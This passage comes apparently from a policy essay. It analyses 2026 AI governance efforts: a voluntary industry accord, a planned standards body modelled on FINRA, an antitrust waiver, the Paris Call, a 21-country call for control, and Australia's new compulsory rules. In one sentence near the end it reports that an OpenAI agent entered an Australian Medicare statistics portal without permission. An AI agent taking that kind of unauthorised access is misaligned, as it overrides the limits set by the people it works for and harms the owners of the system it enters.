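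Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" because their businesses were at stake (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have some reason to watch each other, since one company's accident can bring regulation on them all. But for the same reason they may prefer to keep an accident quiet, much as the US government kept quiet about Israel's nuclear weapons.

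The accord is unlikely to be a grab for power, because it restricts only the companies that signed it. A bigger problem is that it is weak. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had already committed to it. On the same day, Trump said that he would never "stifle" AI and that America was "leading by a lot". He also explained why he had been reluctant to cooperate with China: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." This counts against the view that leading powers will restrict AI out of self-interest, since Trump treated the lead as a reason to do less.

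He nevertheless agreed with Xi Jinping that month to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The accord itself leaves open whether its steps might become law "over time". If Congress made them law, companies would find the same auditors and committees much harder to ignore. Until then, companies can cite the accord when they argue that no law is necessary.

#### The planned standards body

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The details come from unnamed sources. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents,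 and would certify outside auditors.

The companies modelled the plan on FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokers. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA, approves its rules, and can overturn its penalties. The AI body would have no government oversight, and its enforcement powers are unknown.

Unlike the accord, a standards body could end up restricting competitors. 李's article in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, reports that the first round of evaluations is not expected to cover Meta or many developers of open models. The standards might apply to their models later, if those models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the body could make it harder for new competitors to enter, and that open-model developers would have little say in the rules. An early exemption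 would save those developers money, but they might eventually have to meet standards that their largest competitors had written without them.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had originally asked for government oversight, so its absence is not as bad a sign as it looks. 李 reports that the White House drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, but the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The lack of oversight is the body's worst feature, and it is partly due to companies that wanted less regulation. The three companies could still reduce suspicion by giving smaller developers votes on the standards and publishing the reasons for each standard.

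#### The antitrust waiver

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing on how much to produce, because such agreements let them raise prices. An agreement to hold back new AI models could look much the same whether the companies wanted more safety or higher prices. This is why the joint limits in Amodei's September plan would need the government's help, and why Hanley and Rao distrust the request for an exemption.

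A waiver restricts nobody by itself, so most of the six questions apply to the agreements it would permit. Customers would have little to fear if companies could share only incident reports and testing methods, but they might wait longer and pay more if companies could also agree on release dates. People who suspect a cartel can normally take it to court. A waiver would weaken that check, so the government would need to put another in its place.

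During the pandemic in 2020, the US government used the Defense Production Act to let competing companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment, with some protection from antitrust suits. The attorney general first had to find that no less restrictive agreement would achieve the same purpose, and the arrangement was limited to five years. An AI safety waiver that followed this precedent would do well on at least two of the questions, since someone other than the leaders would approve each agreement and the waiver would expire.

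#### The Paris Call

The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), along with ten companies and four people from civil society groups. They committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. This would let a country without its own testing institute use other people's work. The companies also promised mechanisms for shutting models down, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), but the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call "lacks teeth".

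The declaration also includes a promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This could require a great deal of a company in a country with demanding standards, but the rules that Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to obey mostly do not exist yet at the US federal level. All three companies are American, the United States did not sign the declaration, and Congress had not passed a federal law with such standards.

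More pledges have followed. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reported on 4 December that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had agreed to ten principles of responsible development, after King Charles III invited developers to a meeting in Scotland. A company that keeps signing pledges may care about safety, or it may have found that signing requires very little of it. Its behaviour when a pledge would delay an important product is better evidence of its motives.

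### What other countries ask for

Most countries have no leading AI company to restrict but would still suffer from a disaster. On 21 September, a group of them published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission support it (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The countries include Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China are not among them (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026).

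These countries welcome recent efforts to manage the risks but want to go further. They ask for mandatory testing before release, by independent evaluators with enough access to find problems, and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. They would also like UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards, help with verification and call states together when AI passes certain thresholds. Unlike the nuclear treaty, this plan would inspect the leading AI powers first.

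They also want stronger oversight that does not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Their concern is reasonable, because common restrictions such as chip controls and limited model release can leave a hospital in Nairobi without a tool that one in Boston already has. Few of the American measures offer such a hospital anything in return.

Two days later, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told a meeting of the UN Security Council that the world faced three major threats from AI: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. Amodei spoke at the same meeting and named misuse and loss of control as the major risks, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He has written about concentrated power elsewhere, so the omission may be weak evidence of his views.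 But countries outside the leading group have more reason to worry about concentrated power, since somebody else would hold it.

The six questions apply to these countries too. Mandatory testing would mostly burden American and Chinese developers, so the governments asking for it would give up little, much as Canada and Norway gave up little when they promoted the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Some of these governments hope to build their own AI industries and could catch up more easily if the leaders slowed down. Their proposals may still be good. As with Anthropic's proposals, it makes more sense to judge the rules by what they would do than by who would benefit.

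A country outside the leading group can also act alone. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 10 November the Australian government announced compulsory safety rules for developers of the most advanced AI. Developers will have to report incidents quickly and submit their models to independent evaluation, under a new regulator. Australia would have trouble inspecting a data centre in Texas, but it can fine companies that do business with Australians. It expects to pass the law in early 2027 and has not yet said how large the fines will be. If they are small, a company the size of OpenAI could pay them rather than comply.
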